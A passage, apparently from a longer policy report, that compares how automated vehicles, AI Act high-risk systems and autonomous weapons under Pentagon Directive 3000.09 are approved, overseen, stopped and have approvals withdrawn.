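1. An audit of the manufacturer's safety management, including how it finds hazards and approves new software.
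2. A safety case for the driving system.
3. Tests on tracks and roads and in simulators, whose credibility the manufacturer has to demonstrate.
4. Reports from the manufacturer on how the cars perform in service.

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other text belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards. A country that votes for a text under the 1998 agreement has to consider adopting it but doesn't have to do so. Whichever text a country uses, its cities and states can still require permits for a taxi service.

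Fixed pass marks are worth avoiding because a manufacturer that knows the test can tune its car to pass, and no practical list of tests covers more than a tiny part of what happens on roads. An audit also remains useful after a software update, because it examines the process that produced the update. But like Waymo's pooled safety record, an audit doesn't show that a particular release is safe, so somebody still has to check each one.

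The drawback is that two authorities can disagree about the same safety case. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement generally accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to whichever authority it expects to be most lenient. A short list of compulsory tests alongside the safety case would at least set minimum requirements, for instance on where a car may stop.

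When a manufacturer changes an approved vehicle, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or ask for more tests. The regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and no authority has yet used it to approve or refuse a car.

### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee any system the Act classes as high-risk while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and to stop it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Overseers who are aware of a risk may still not have time to act on it, as the Patriot crews found.

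Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust and requires protection against manipulated training data and adversarial inputs. It gives no numbers; the provider chooses accuracy measures suited to the task and declares the results in the instructions.

Neither article applies to many of the machines discussed so far. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Cars and civilian drones have their own safety laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. For example, the articles do apply directly to an AI safety component in a city's traffic-signal network, where stopping safely might mean switching the lights to a fixed timetable.

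In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, and they must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This kind of advance agreement would help with reprogramming weapons, but it works only if the provider describes the changes narrowly. A description such as "the model will improve with new data" would cover almost any change.

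### Who can say no, and who can take it back

| Rules | Who judges | Main evidence | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt | Tests, safeguards and legal reviews | The directive sets out no procedure |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | Audit, safety case, tests and reports from service | The authority that gave it |
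| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under self-certification | The manufacturer, with government checks later | The same kinds of evidence | No approval to withdraw, but a regulator can order a recall |
| AI Act, most stand-alone systems | The provider | Its own documentation and tests | A national authority can restrict or withdraw the system |

The Pentagon's reviewers are senior and can demand secret test data, but they belong to the organization that wants the weapon. A vehicle authority is independent of the manufacturer but may rely heavily on the manufacturer's data and expertise. Self-assessment is the weakest arrangement in principle, but how weak it is in practice depends on whether the national authorities check many systems after release or wait for complaints.

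Directive 3000.09 has no procedure for withdrawing an approval, which matters because the conditions behind an approval can change. The directive requires monitoring for changes that call for more tests, and commanders can presumably stop using a weapon they distrust, but it does not say that anyone must suspend the weapon during those tests. A revised directive could fix this in one sentence, for example by automatically suspending approval after an unintended engagement until one of the original reviewers restores it. The Pentagon might reasonably want an exception for a weapon that is defending people at the time.

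A regulator's power to withdraw approval is also useful only if the regulator finds out what went wrong, so it mattered whether Cruise had told California that its car dragged a pedestrian.
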